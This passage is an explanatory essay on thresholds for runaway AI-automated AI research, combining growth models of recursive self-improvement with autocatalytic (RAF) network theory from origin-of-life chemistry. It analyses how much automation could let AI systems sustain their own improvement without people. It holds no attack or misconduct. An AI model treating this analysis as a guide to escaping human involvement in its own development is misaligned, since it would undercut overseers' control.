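# Phase transitions in AI-automated AI research: how much automation would set off runaway progress

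## The feedback loop and three different thresholds

AI research automation means using AI systems to design, build and test new AI systems. It creates a feedback loop because more capable AI can do more of the research, which in turn produces more capable AI. Such loops are common in technology. Better computer chips, for instance, run better software for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and argue that the AI case may differ in degree, because AI systems could take over a growing share of the work and possibly all of it. The question is whether the loop has a threshold past which progress would feed itself, and how much automation it would take to reach it.

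### What AI research consists of

Most current AI research concerns large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. A training run sets those parameters by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of chips, and a large run can take three months or more. Researchers also do a great deal of other work around each run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, sorts that work by the two main research jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, try to make it run faster, and collect or generate data.

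A better model can help with all of this, though unevenly. In 2025 Toner and colleagues saw most of the value in engineering, especially coding. Models also graded other models' answers and filtered training data, which once took human judgement. One workshop participant had used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built without them. By November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents were running experiments and repairing research infrastructure, and in some projects AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

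Better software can enlarge the workforce as well as improve it. If a new model does the same work with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. A related measure, algorithmic efficiency (A), is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

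AI can speed up its own development through hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a loop through chip technology, in which AI designs better chips, and a loop through chip production, in which AI and robots build more of them. The delays differ widely. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining an existing one takes much less. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making enough of the new chips to match the existing stock of old ones takes many months, and a new chip factory takes years. There is also a loop through the wider economy, since capable AI earns money that buys more chips. Much of the work on thresholds starts from software, the fastest loop, and treats the stock of chips as fixed.

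### Good's argument and the objection to it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines too, so it could design an even better one. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Growth theorists, the economists who study where long-run growth comes from, object that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort. Design problems may therefore get harder faster than the machines solving them get better, in which case each new machine would take longer to arrive than the last. Cunningham and colleagues argue directly against Good that the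 ability to build a better machine does not guarantee an explosion if returns diminish or if some other input limits the feedback loop.

Good's conclusion also runs together three events that can happen separately.

- *Closure* is the point at which the loop can run without people. The word comes from the theory of catalytic networks, where catalytic closure means that every step is helped by something the network itself makes or is freely given.
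- *Self-sustaining acceleration* is progress whose growth rate keeps rising although staff, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.
- *Divergence* is growth that becomes infinite at a finite date in a mathematical model. Mathematicians call that date a singularity.

These thresholds are easy to confuse because researchers use the same terms differently. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, whereas Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the phrase even to cases where people do almost all the work. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely even if they expect the same things to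 happen.

### A law with three regimes

Economists describe the strength of such effects with elasticities. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by one per cent and other inputs stay the same. If one per cent more researchers produce 0.6 per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.6.

The simplest model of the loop needs only one of these numbers:

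dA/dt = A^φ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. The exponent φ is the elasticity of that speed with respect to the current level of efficiency, A. It combines two effects of past progress, which helps further research but also makes further improvements harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(φ−1), which falls as A rises if φ is below one, stays constant if φ equals one, and rises if φ is above one.

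If A starts at 1 and t is in years, growth begins at 100 per cent a year whatever the value of φ. The solution is A = (1 + (1 − φ)t)^(1/(1−φ)) for φ ≠ 1 and the exponential e^t for φ = 1.

| Years elapsed | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | diverges |

Growth below the threshold slows but doesn't stop. With φ = 0.8, the growth rate has halved by year five, but A has still risen 32-fold. After one year, the three columns are close enough that ordinary measurement error could hide the differences between them.

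Physicists use the term phase transition for an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour as one quantity, the control parameter, passes a critical value. For example, water freezes when its temperature, the control parameter, falls below 0°C at ordinary pressure. In the law above, φ is the control parameter and its critical value is one. The system's eventual fate changes abruptly at that value, but the change may not show in the near term. After five years, φ = 0.99 gives about 132, φ = 1 (exponential growth) gives about 148, and φ = 1.01 gives about 169. The φ = 1.01 curve does not diverge until year 100, so a laboratory could cross the critical value and see nothing unusual for a long time.

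Another candidate for the control parameter is α, the share of research tasks that AI can do without a human. It is closer to what companies can observe, but the law alone doesn't determine whether any particular value of α corresponds to φ = 1.

### Acceleration without infinity

In this law, acceleration and divergence have the same threshold, because any φ above one produces an infinite value in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. A growth law diverges if the times taken by successive gains add up to a finite total. If dA/dt = A log A and A starts above one, growth outruns every exponential, but the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. On Ord's account, a law of that shape could hold if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number.

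Ord grants that this is a narrow case. A broader reason to separate the two thresholds is that real feedback loops run in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however steep the law is. With φ = 1.2 again, but with improvements feeding back only once every three months, A reaches about 2,400 at year five, when the smooth version diverges.

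A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord illustrates this with a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers do the work that doubles computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No factory or training run could keep to that timetable, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

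When a model predicts an infinite value at a finite date, physicists commonly conclude that the model must fail somewhere before that date, and Ord recommends the same reading here. The curve might still fit well across an enormous range of capability before some limit takes over. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore the threshold that matters for actual AI progress, since divergence is mostly a property of the equations.

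### Why full automation does not settle it

Closure has not happened. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had not seen, and the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains. But progress can speed up well before closure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR that progress at the AI company Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI's contribution. This doubling is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the rate to keep rising with outside inputs fixed.

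Suppose closure did come. What happens next depends on two quantities in a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human staff, L is constant and φ is 1 − β. Since β is positive, φ is below one and growth fades.

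Under full automation, the labour L comes from AI systems running on chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, L rises in proportion to A, and replacing L by A in the equation turns the exponent into 1 + λ − β. This exceeds one only if λ is larger than β or, in the form that Chan and colleagues use, if the ratio r = λ/β is above one. In other words, doubling research effort must eventually more than double software quality.

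So growth could speed up in one fully automated laboratory and slow down in another, depending only on how fast good ideas run out (β). Let λ be 0.6 in both. If β is 0.8, φ is 0.8 and the growth rate declines. If β is 0.4, φ is 1.2 and the growth rate rises.

Substituting A for L assumes that labour rises in proportion to A. This is reasonable when A measures how efficiently an AI model runs, because greater efficiency allows more copies to run. When A measures how efficiently companies can train an AI model, the gains appear as more capable researchers rather than more numerous ones, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption of a proportional rise in labour potentially questionable. Ord goes further and argues that models of this type describe an explosion of labour, and that an explosion of intelligence has yet to be modelled.

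Closure could cause a very large one-off jump in the speed of progress even below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. A thousandfold increase in labour with λ = 0.6 multiplies the speed of progress by about 63. With φ at 0.8, A would then have to rise a billionfold before the growth rate fell back to its pre-automation level. These figures follow from the formula alone and ignore the chips that experiments need, which could make the jump much smaller.

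Self-sustaining acceleration can also begin before AI research is fully automated. The definition that Cunningham and colleagues use requires human labour to stay fixed, but not to be zero. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the next improvement directly, by making it easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making the AI systems that help look for it more capable. These effects add up. If the direct effect has an elasticity of 0.6 and the indirect effect contributes 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates while people still do part of the work.

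Neither figure is fixed. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the training process, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once such gains run out, the elasticity drops, and the total can fall back below one after what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

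## When a random catalytic network becomes self-sustaining

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Almost every reaction in a living cell depends on one, usually an enzyme made by the cell itself. This makes the origin of life puzzling, because the reactions that produce the catalysts seem to need them already. To resolve the puzzle, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in 1971 that a mixture with enough kinds of molecules would almost certainly contain a group whose members catalyse one another's production. Such a group is called an autocatalytic set, which *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (2023) describes as a reaction network that is both self-catalysing and self-sustaining. The theory that grew out of Kauffman's idea defines this kind of closure exactly and shows how much catalysis it requires.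 The definition could also apply to research tasks instead of reactions.

### Food, reactions and catalysts

A reaction system consists of a set of molecule types, the reactions that turn some types into others, and a list of which molecules catalyse which reactions. Some of the molecules make up the food set, meaning that the surroundings supply them freely. Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011), in *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, call a group of reactions a RAF set if it meets two conditions:

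- The group can make all its reactants, step by step, starting from food.
- Every reaction in the group has at least one catalyst that is food or that the group can make from food.

RAF stands for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". The set only has to be autocatalytic as a whole, so no single molecule has to catalyse its own production.

Take a small system in which the food is a and b, and no reaction makes x.

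| Reaction | Reactants | Product | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c | d |
| 2 | b, c | d | c |
| 3 | c, d | e | x |

Hordijk and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the largest RAF set in any such system by discarding reactions that cannot belong to one.

1. List everything that the reactions could make from the food, ignoring catalysts for the moment. Here a and b give c, then b and c give d, then c and d give e, so the list is a, b, c, d, e.
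2. Remove every reaction that has a reactant missing from the list or has no catalyst on it. Reaction 3 drops out, because x is not on the list.
3. Repeat with the reactions that remain, until a round removes nothing. The new list is a, b, c, d. Reactions 1 and 2 both pass, so they form the largest RAF set.

Removing one reaction can force the removal of others. If reaction 1 were catalyzed by e instead of d, losing reaction 3 would remove e from the list. Reaction 1 would then be removed, followed by reaction 2 for lack of c, and the system would contain no RAF set.

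Reactions 1 and 2 sustain each other once they are running, but at the start there is no d to catalyse reaction 1, because d comes from reaction 2, which uses c, which comes from reaction 1. A catalyst only speeds up a reaction that can also happen slowly without it, so reaction 1 runs uncatalysed until a little c has formed, and the catalysed reactions then take over. Hordijk and Steel (2016) point out in *Autocatalytic Sets in Polymer Networks with Variable Catalysis Distributions* that a RAF set may therefore take a random length of time to get going, after which its concentration can grow exponentially.

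A missing reactant is more serious than a missing catalyst. *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* (Hordijk, Smith and Steel, 2015) gives the example of three products, each made from food and another of the three. They form a closed loop, but it can never start from food alone, so it isn't a RAF set.

### Kauffman's argument and Lifson's objection

Kauffman worked with a simplified chemistry, now known as the binary polymer model. Its molecules are strings of 0s and 1s, up to a maximum length n, that represent chain molecules such as proteins. A reaction either joins two strings or cuts one in two. In the usual version, the food consists of the six strings with one or two units. Nobody knows in general which molecules catalyse which reactions, so Kauffman assigned the catalysts at random, giving every molecule the same small probability p of catalysing any given reaction.

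A string of ten units has nine bonds, so there are nine ways to make it by joining two shorter strings, and longer strings have more. As n rises, the number of molecule types roughly doubles with each extra unit, and the number of reactions grows faster still. With p fixed, each reaction has more potential catalysts. In *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, Kauffman (2011) writes that at first only isolated reactions have a catalyst, then pairs of adjoining ones, then clusters, until a few more catalysed reactions join the clusters into one giant connected network. Kauffman argues that the system is then certain to contain an autocatalytic set.

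Lifson (1997), in *On the Crucial Stages in the Origin of Animate Matter*, concluded that this proof "cannot be true". Lifson objected partly on biological grounds, arguing that metabolism is a set of reactions that regulate one another for the survival of the whole, and that only natural selection can produce such coordination. Later mathematical work took up Lifson's objection to the fixed probability p. If p stays the same while the number of reactions grows exponentially, the number of reactions that each molecule catalyses must grow exponentially too. With p at one in a million, a molecule catalyses about 38 reactions on average when n is 20 and about 60,000 when n is 30, whereas real catalysts are far more selective.

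### How much catalysis is enough

The objection is right about what happens if p stays fixed and n keeps rising. But the autocatalytic set appears long before catalysis reaches those levels. To see this, one has to track the level of catalysis, f, which is the average number of reactions that one molecule catalyses. In 2004 Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel generated random networks by computer and used an early version of the algorithm to check each one for a RAF set. In 2011 Hordijk and colleagues repeated the simulations for n from 7 to 20, with between 100 and 1,000 networks at each step. They looked for the value of f at which half of the networks contained a RAF set, and the results fitted a line that is almost flat:

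f = 1.097 + 0.0189n

The table combines this line with the numbers of molecules and reactions in the model, counting each join and the matching cut as one reaction.

| n | Molecule types | Reactions | f needed | p needed | f if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 16,388 | 1.29 | 1 in 12,700 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 65,534 | 851,972 | 1.38 | 1 in 617,000 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 37,748,740 | 1.48 | 1 in 25.6 million | 38 |

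So each molecule has to catalyse only one or two reactions, even in a network with millions of them. The exponential growth in the last column comes from holding p fixed, and a self-sustaining set doesn't need it.

Hordijk and colleagues consider these levels chemically plausible. They take one in a million as a realistic value for p, citing experiments on how often a random peptide (a short protein chain) binds to an arbitrary target. At about that probability, some 65,000 molecule types are enough. But a catalyst must do more than bind, so these experiments are at best a rough guide to p.

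Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, proved that f needs to grow at most linearly with n. Their proof depends on the probability q that a given reaction has no catalyst in the network. There are about n times as many reactions as molecules, so if each molecule catalyses f reactions, each reaction has about k = f/n catalysts on average. This makes q about e^(−k), whatever the size of the network.

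Suppose first that k is close to zero. Any RAF set has to begin with a reaction between two food molecules. There are only a few dozen such reactions, and their number doesn't grow with n. When k is small enough, probably none of them has a catalyst, so no RAF set exists.

Now suppose that k is large. A string with s + 1 units can form through s different joins, and all of them lack a catalyst with probability q^s. There are 2^(s+1) strings of that length, so the expected number that no catalysed join can make is 2(2q)^s. Adding these up over all lengths beyond the food gives a geometric series, and the probability of a RAF set is at least

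1 − 2(2q)² / (1 − 2q)

provided that q is below one half. With k = 4 this comes to more than 0.99 for every n, so the result does not depend on the network being enormous.

However, for an even chance of a RAF set at n = 20, the proof requires an f of about 33, some 22 times the level in the simulations. One reason is that it guarantees a set that makes every molecule in the network, when a much smaller set would be enough. Another is that it uses only reactions that join molecules and ignores those that cut them. When Hordijk and Steel imposed both restrictions on their simulations, the required f rose by 1.51 for each unit of n, close to the 1.63 in the proof. Without the restrictions, it rose by only 0.02.

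The low threshold for a RAF set depends on some reactions occasionally running slowly without a catalyst. If every catalyst must be present before its reaction first runs, the exponential requirement returns. Reactions 1 and 2 in the example above would fail this test because d is absent at the start. Mossel and Steel proved that a network meeting this stricter condition becomes likely only when each molecule catalyses a fixed fraction of all the reactions. At n = 20, their bound implies that an even chance of such a network requires at least 44,000 catalysed reactions per molecule, compared with about 1.5 for a RAF set.

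### The shape of the transition

The change is abrupt in Kauffman's version of the model. With p at one in 100,000, Hordijk and colleagues found no RAF sets for n up to 12. They found one in 98.2 per cent of networks at n = 13 and in every network from n = 14. Between n = 12 and n = 13, f rises from about 0.8 to 1.8.

The existence of an exact critical value is still a conjecture. Mossel and Steel's theorem covers only the cases where f/n goes to zero or to infinity as the network grows. Hordijk and Steel suggest that, in very large networks, the probability jumps from zero to one at a single value of f/n, perhaps near 0.02.

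The abruptness also depends on how catalysis is spread among the molecules. Hordijk and Steel considered an extreme case in which each molecule catalyses either every reaction or none. A single catalyst is then enough for a RAF set to exist, and the probability of a RAF set is about 1 − e^(−k), where k is again f/n. This probability rises gradually, from 10 per cent at k = 0.1 to 63 per cent at k = 1 and 95 per cent at k = 3. The average level of catalysis still has to grow in proportion to n, but there is no sharp threshold.

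Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, measured the largest RAF sets at the point where half of the networks have one. These sets contained about 15 per cent of all reactions in small networks and about 6 per cent at n = 16, whereas Kauffman had originally expected the first autocatalytic set to include most of the network. Many of the largest sets also contained smaller RAF sets. A set that could not lose any reaction without ceasing to be a RAF set was about half the size of the largest one in small networks, and about a quarter at n = 16.

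These sets are still large in absolute terms. Hordijk and Steel simulated 30 networks with n = 10 near the threshold that contained a RAF set, and the largest set in each had between 1,147 and 1,732 reactions. They also cite a proof that in Kauffman's model, very small sets are highly unlikely at the level of catalysis where RAF sets first appear. A large network therefore tends to go from having no RAF set to having a large one, without first forming a small one that gradually grows.

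Kauffman and Roli (2024) call this a first-order phase transition. Physicists use that term when some property of the system jumps at the critical point, as the density of water does when it freezes. In a continuous transition, the property grows smoothly from zero. Kauffman and Roli base the label on a comparison with random graphs, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied in 1959. If one draws lines between randomly chosen pairs of dots, a giant connected cluster appears once there are half as many lines as dots. But the cluster's share of the dots grows smoothly from zero as lines are added. In a very large graph, it is about 4 per cent at 0.51 lines per dot and about 18 per cent at 0.55. This transition is therefore continuous, so the comparison is evidence against calling the catalytic transition first-order.

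Whether the transition to RAF sets is continuous or abrupt may depend on which property one measures. The first sets make up a smaller share of all reactions as n grows, which would fit a continuous transition. But a RAF set can include only reactions that have a catalyst, and the fitted values of f imply that near the threshold only about 22 per cent do at n = 7 and 10 per cent at n = 16. By this rough calculation, the largest RAF set contains about two thirds of the catalysed reactions at both sizes, which looks more like a jump. Simulations of networks this small cannot settle which kind of transition it is.

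### When a few molecules do most of the catalysis

Kauffman's model treats all molecules as equally good catalysts. In real biochemistry, a few molecules catalyse very many reactions and many catalyse none. Hordijk and Steel simulated this with a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. RAF sets often formed around the most active molecules. The level of catalysis needed did not seem to rise with n when n was small, but it began to rise slowly from about n = 16.

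Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, worked out what happens when the inequality is more extreme. They give each molecule a random weight. Its chance of catalysing a reaction rises with that weight and with an intensity shared by all molecules. The probability that a weight exceeds w is w^(−τ), so a smaller τ makes very large weights more likely.

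If τ is above one, the weights have a finite average and inequality among them makes little difference. In that case, RAF sets disappear from large networks if the intensity falls towards zero. If τ is below one, the theoretical average is infinite, because the largest weight outgrows all the others as the sample grows. With τ at one half, the largest of a million weights is typically around a trillion, and the average weight in the network rises in proportion to the number of molecules. This rise can offset an intensity that falls almost as fast as the number of molecules grows, so a RAF set still appears with probability approaching one. Under a slightly stronger condition, a single molecule catalyses every reaction in a RAF set.

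The linear rule for f still holds. Hordijk and Steel had already proved that the average level of catalysis must grow in proportion to n however unequal the molecules are, as long as chance alone decides which reactions each one catalyses. But a few highly active molecules can supply that average while a typical molecule contributes almost nothing, in which case the typical molecule's activity is a poor guide to how close the network is to closure.

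Kim and Sönmez also prove that the older criteria can fail when some reactions are easier to catalyse than others, because f, the average number of reactions each molecule catalyses, can then be misleading. If every molecule catalyses thousands of reactions but none between food molecules, no RAF set can start, however high f is. If every molecule catalyses only the same single reaction, and that reaction joins two food molecules, the reaction is a RAF set by itself, even though f is only one and f/n goes to zero as the network grows. Kim and Sönmez therefore count catalysis separately for each reaction. As the network grows, a RAF set becomes almost certain if even the reaction with the least catalytic support gets ever more of it, and almost impossible if that support vanishes for every reaction between food molecules.

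### Inhibitors and real networks

A molecule can also block a reaction. Hordijk and Steel added random inhibitors to networks with n = 10, in which each molecule catalysed four reactions on average and blocked six. All ten networks they tried still had a RAF set free of inhibition, but the sets they found had around 2,600 reactions, compared with about 6,400 when they ignored the inhibitors. If inhibition rises in step with catalysis, self-sustaining sets can exist only at intermediate levels of catalysis, because none form below that range and inhibitors block them all above it.

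Experiments and databases offer some support for the theory outside random models. Chemists have built autocatalytic sets from DNA, RNA and peptides, including one with nine peptides. Hordijk and Steel report that the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli* contains a RAF set of nearly 1,800 reactions. Kauffman and Roli cite computer analyses that found autocatalytic sets of small molecules in all 6,700 bacteria and other prokaryotes examined, although nobody has yet shown that these sets can reproduce in a test tube. These findings establish that living chemistry has the required structure, but not that it arose when a random network crossed a threshold, because evolution has had billions of years to shape these networks.

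A RAF set is not enough for growth either. Its definition specifies which molecules a network can make but not how fast it makes them. Side reactions could use up a reactant faster than the set replaces it. Hordijk and colleagues therefore treat a RAF set as a minimum condition for self-sustaining chemistry.

### Jain and Krishna's model and the dominant eigenvalue

The physicists Sanjay Jain and Sandeep Krishna proposed a simpler model in 1998 that does track amounts over time. It assumes food is plentiful, so it leaves out the reactants and includes only the catalysis. Each molecule type is a dot, and an arrow runs from A to B if A catalyses the production of B. An autocatalytic set is a group of dots in which each dot receives an arrow from a member of the group. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* includes an example of such a set that is also a RAF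 set.

Any such group must contain a closed loop. Following the arrows backwards from any member always leads to another member, and since the group is finite, the path must eventually return to one it has already visited. A single number, the dominant eigenvalue of the network's matrix, is enough to detect the loop. The matrix is a square table with a 1 wherever one molecule catalyses another and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a list of amounts by this matrix gives one round of production, in which each unit of a molecule yields one unit of everything it catalyses. The dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which the amounts grow per round in the long run.

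| Arrows | Dominant eigenvalue | Effect of repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A→B, B→C | 0 | Nothing is left after three rounds |
| A→B, B→C, C→A | 1 | The amounts circulate without growing |
| A→B, B→C, C→A, B→A | 1.32 | The amounts grow by about 32 per cent a round |

If each arrow is either present or absent, the dominant eigenvalue is 0 when the network has no closed loop and at least 1 when it has one. Adding a single arrow can therefore raise the eigenvalue from 0 to 1, as C→A does in the table.

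The dominant eigenvalue is more informative when links differ in strength. Suppose a unit of A yields 2 units of B, a unit of B yields 1 of C, and a unit of C yields 0.4 of A. Each trip round the loop multiplies the amounts by 0.8, so they shrink even though the loop is closed. The dominant eigenvalue is the cube root of 0.8, or about 0.93.

Loops can also combine, so two molecules can grow together even if neither could sustain itself alone. If each yields 0.6 units of itself and 0.5 units of the other, the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1 and the amounts grow. Economists also use the dominant eigenvalue to judge whether linked feedback loops in research and production will accelerate.

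In Jain and Krishna's model the network itself also changes. Each time the amounts of the molecules settle into stable proportions, the model replaces the least abundant molecule with a new one that has random arrows. For a long time the dominant eigenvalue stays at zero and the replacements have no lasting effect. Eventually a new molecule happens to close a loop. The loop and the molecules it feeds form a set that dominates the population, so the model now removes molecules outside the set. Each new molecule that receives an arrow from the set joins it, and the set grows exponentially until it includes the whole network. After that, the model has to remove the least abundant member of the set, and if the loop depends on that molecule, the set can collapse.

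## Treating research tasks as a catalytic network

A RAF set can be defined for any system that has a list of items, a list of steps that turn some items into others, and a record of which items help with which steps. AI research fits this description if research tasks take the place of chemical reactions.

| Catalytic network | AI research |
|---|---|
| Molecule | A research product, such as a dataset, a piece of code, a test result or a trained model |
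| Reaction | A research task, which turns some products into others |
| Catalyst | An AI capability that does the task without a human |
| Reaction running slowly without a catalyst | A task that a person does |
| Food set | Chips, power and data from outside |
| Level of catalysis, f | The average number of tasks that one capability automates |
| RAF set | A group of tasks that AI can keep doing with inputs and capabilities that the group itself produces |

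Suppose a network has three tasks. The first turns data into practice problems, the second trains a raw model on them, and the third turns the raw model into a reliable research assistant. The assistant can do the first two tasks, but only a person can do the third. The RAF algorithm removes the third task because it has no catalyst. The network then cannot make an assistant, so the other two tasks lose their catalyst and are removed too. AI does two thirds of the tasks, yet no part of the network sustains itself. Without a person, the existing assistant would keep working, but the network could not produce its successor.

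The result also depends on what counts as food. Treating chips as food suits a software intelligence explosion, which by definition runs on a fixed stock of chips. If the loop had to make its own chips, many more tasks would need a catalyst.

### The nearest published threshold

No published study appears to have computed a RAF threshold for AI research. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports an earlier proposal to describe self-improving AI as an autocatalytic set. *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* applies RAF networks to the internal organisation of AI systems and finds only limited closure within single tasks. Neither paper addresses how much automation would close the research loop.

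The nearest equivalent is a condition that Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives from a model of delayed feedback rather than from catalytic networks:

R = χa / σ

The parameter a measures how strongly a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing impeded it. A fraction χ of that gain reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further improvements get harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above one and fades if R is below one.

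Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but χ varies by degree, whereas a set of tasks either is a RAF set or isn't. The value of χ can also be high while people still do part of the work, as long as they efficiently check AI's results and pass them on.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and then falls below one again as improvements get harder. Capability gets halfway to the model's upper limit in about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. In another scenario, R never reaches one, but capability still reaches the halfway mark almost three years earlier than it would without feedback. Several laboratories that are each below the threshold can cross it together if enough of their improvements spread between them. These figures are illustrative, because existing data do not give separate estimates of a, χ and σ.

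### RAF models of culture

The closest precedent for applying RAF theory outside chemistry is research on the origin of human culture. *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (Gabora and Steel, 2017) replaces molecules with mental representations, such as memories, concepts and ideas. Innate concepts are the food set, and learning and reflection are the reactions. A catalyst is anything that brings a representation to mind, either an outside stimulus or another representation.

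The model starts from a mind in which only outside stimuli can trigger a thought. As brains grew, memories held more detail and overlapped more, so one memory could call up another. The number of possible links between memories grows faster than the number of memories, so past some threshold the links form a connected web and the mind can sustain a train of thought without outside prompting. The comparable change in AI research would be from systems that need a person to set each task to systems whose results prompt the next one.

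Gabora and Steel (2020), in *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution*, apply the approach to the hand axes that appeared about 1.76 million years ago. Making the earlier stone flakes required only repeated striking, but making a hand axe took an ordered series of different actions. Gabora and Steel represent the concepts behind these actions (edging, thinning and shaping) as new products of the network.

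The archaeological record fits this account only loosely. It includes the tools themselves, and skulls about 25 per cent larger than those of an earlier human species. It does not show how often one idea called up another, which we would need to know to estimate the threshold. Gabora and Steel also warn that numerical results about chemical networks do not carry over directly to minds. And tools changed little for more than a million years after the hand axe appeared, so if closure did happen then, rapid progress did not follow.

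There is also some evidence of catalytic loops in modern technology. *Technology networks* (2017) detects an autocatalytic structure in patent databases and tracks how the network of patent categories changed. It does not model why the network changed, so it does not establish that innovation took off at a threshold.

### The combinatorial-innovation equation

A second line of work asks how fast inventions accumulate when people make new ones by combining old ones. Its central formula is the TAP equation, named after Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, which holds that existing things limit what can come next. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from this form:

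M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ s(i) × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of different goods or tools at step t. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and s(i) is the chance that a given combination of i items yields something new and useful. The sum runs over combinations of every size.

Steel and colleagues turn this into a random process in which items arise one at a time. They prove that if no item disappears, the number of items reaches infinity in finite time with probability one. Their example starts with 10 items, and each combination of i items produces a new one with probability 0.01^i per step, so n items produce new ones at a rate of 1.01^n − 1 per step. On average, the first new item takes almost ten steps to appear, and the number of items reaches infinity after about 242. By the same formula, growth from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those steps, growth from 100 to 1,000 takes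 another 47, and all later growth takes less than a hundredth of a step.

The outcome is less certain when items can also disappear. Steel and colleagues gave each item a one per cent chance of disappearing at every step and ran the simulation ten times. Seven runs exploded and three died out. Either outcome was possible until a run reached about 100 items, after which it quickly exploded.

The evidence for the equation is that its curve resembles some historical ones. Our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the late Stone Age and thousands by the time of Mesopotamia, and there are now billions of different goods. World economic output over the past two thousand years has a similar shape. Steel and colleagues left fitting the equation to such data for future work, and they concede that ordinary growth whose rate rose once, around the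 industrial revolution, might explain the economic curve. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) argues that the equation also roughly describes the history of molecules and living species, and takes this as a sign that it captures something fundamental. But these loose matches are weak support, because many growth laws produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

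The equation also leaves out the resources that research requires. It gives every combination a chance to succeed at every step, however many there are. Even with at most four items per combination, 100 items allow about four million combinations, and 1,000 allow about 42 billion. In AI research, each trial uses chips and time, so a laboratory could test only a shrinking fraction of the combinations as the number of items grew.

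### When each product has only one route

Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, combined the two approaches. They used the TAP process to generate a network of goods, each made from up to four earlier ones. They then chose at random which goods would catalyze the production of others, as hammers, conveyor belts and computers do in a real economy. They ran each simulation until there were at least 1,000 goods, and used the RAF algorithm to look for a self-sustaining set.

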